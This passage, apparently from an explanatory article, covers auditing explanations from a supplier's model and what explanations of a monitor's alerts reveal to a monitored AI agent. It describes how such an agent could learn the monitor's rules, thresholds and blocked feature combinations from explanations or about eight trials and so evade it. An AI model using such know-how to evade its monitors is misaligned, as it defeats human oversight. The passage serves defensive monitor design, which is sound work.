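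A customer who has the model can also check an abductive explanation with a second tool or a proof certificate. Checking any explanation is much harder without the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) finds that outsiders who can only collect a supplier's verdicts and explanations and test them for consistency may need an enormous number of queries, especially when there are many features.

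*XAudit* (2022) points out that such outsiders can't detect a supplier that takes all its answers from a different model. One remedy is to give the model to a trusted third party, who answers the auditor's questions. The paper also advises auditors who expect dishonest answers to work without one type of rule-based explanation, which agrees with the argument from opposed interests.

*ExpProof* (2025) offers a cryptographic alternative for suppliers that want to keep the model secret. The supplier publishes a commitment that ties it to one model, then provides a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation. The proof lets the customer verify that the explanation was computed correctly from the committed model, without revealing the model. The supplier therefore cannot substitute another model or invent an explanation. The proof would not reveal a planted exception, because the supplier could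 commit to a model that was already corrupted.

### What an explanation reveals to the monitored party

The full list of explanations is the best protection against a supplier that discloses them selectively, but it is also the most harmful thing to reveal to a hostile agent. If the monitored agent sees {A, B} after the midday alert, it learns one combination to avoid. If it sees all three explanations of the night alert, it learns the entire monitor, because together they show that any two signs raise an alert.

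An inflated explanation can reveal exact thresholds, such as 50 megabytes and 30 minutes. SHAP scores reveal other information, for example that working in office hours counted in the agent's favour at midday.

An agent can learn from being blocked even without an explanation. It can learn every verdict of the three-feature monitor in eight trials. With hundreds of features, trial and error takes much longer, and explanations can shorten it. *Cutpurse* (2026) cites work showing that feature-importance scores can reduce the number of queries needed to evade or copy a model.

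In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies that used explanations to copy models or recover private data. They conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting and that no defence always works. They also identify five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation, only one of which is direct release by the system. For example, an AI agent with access to a company's ticket system might read an explanation that an analyst pasted into an incident report.

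A team that has to give the agent or its user a reason for an alert can leave out sensitive features. *Beyond Verification* (2025) calls a decision "fully open" if at least one of its abductive explanations contains no sensitive feature. The night alert is fully open if B is the sensitive feature, so the team can truthfully report {A, C} without revealing that it watches the credentials file.

A supplier could make the same selection to mislead a customer. The two cases differ in whether someone independent can see the other explanations, so the team should keep the full list for an auditor. The team can't select at midday, when {A, B} is the only explanation. If it refuses to explain that alert but explains others, the agent may infer that a sensitive feature was involved.

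Keeping the model completely secret also has drawbacks. Researchers in *strategic classification* study people who change their features to get a better verdict from a model. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that hiding the model leads people to try to learn it and then game what they learn. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, show that secrecy can make a model's decisions worse when people respond to an average of its past versions.

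*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that partial disclosure is sometimes best, and *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) treats what to reveal as something to optimise along with the model. These results come from mathematical models of applicants and lenders, not from tests on AI agents. Until such tests exist, it is safer to assume that a capable agent will eventually learn the monitor's rules, and to check whether the monitor would still catch an attack by an agent that knew them.
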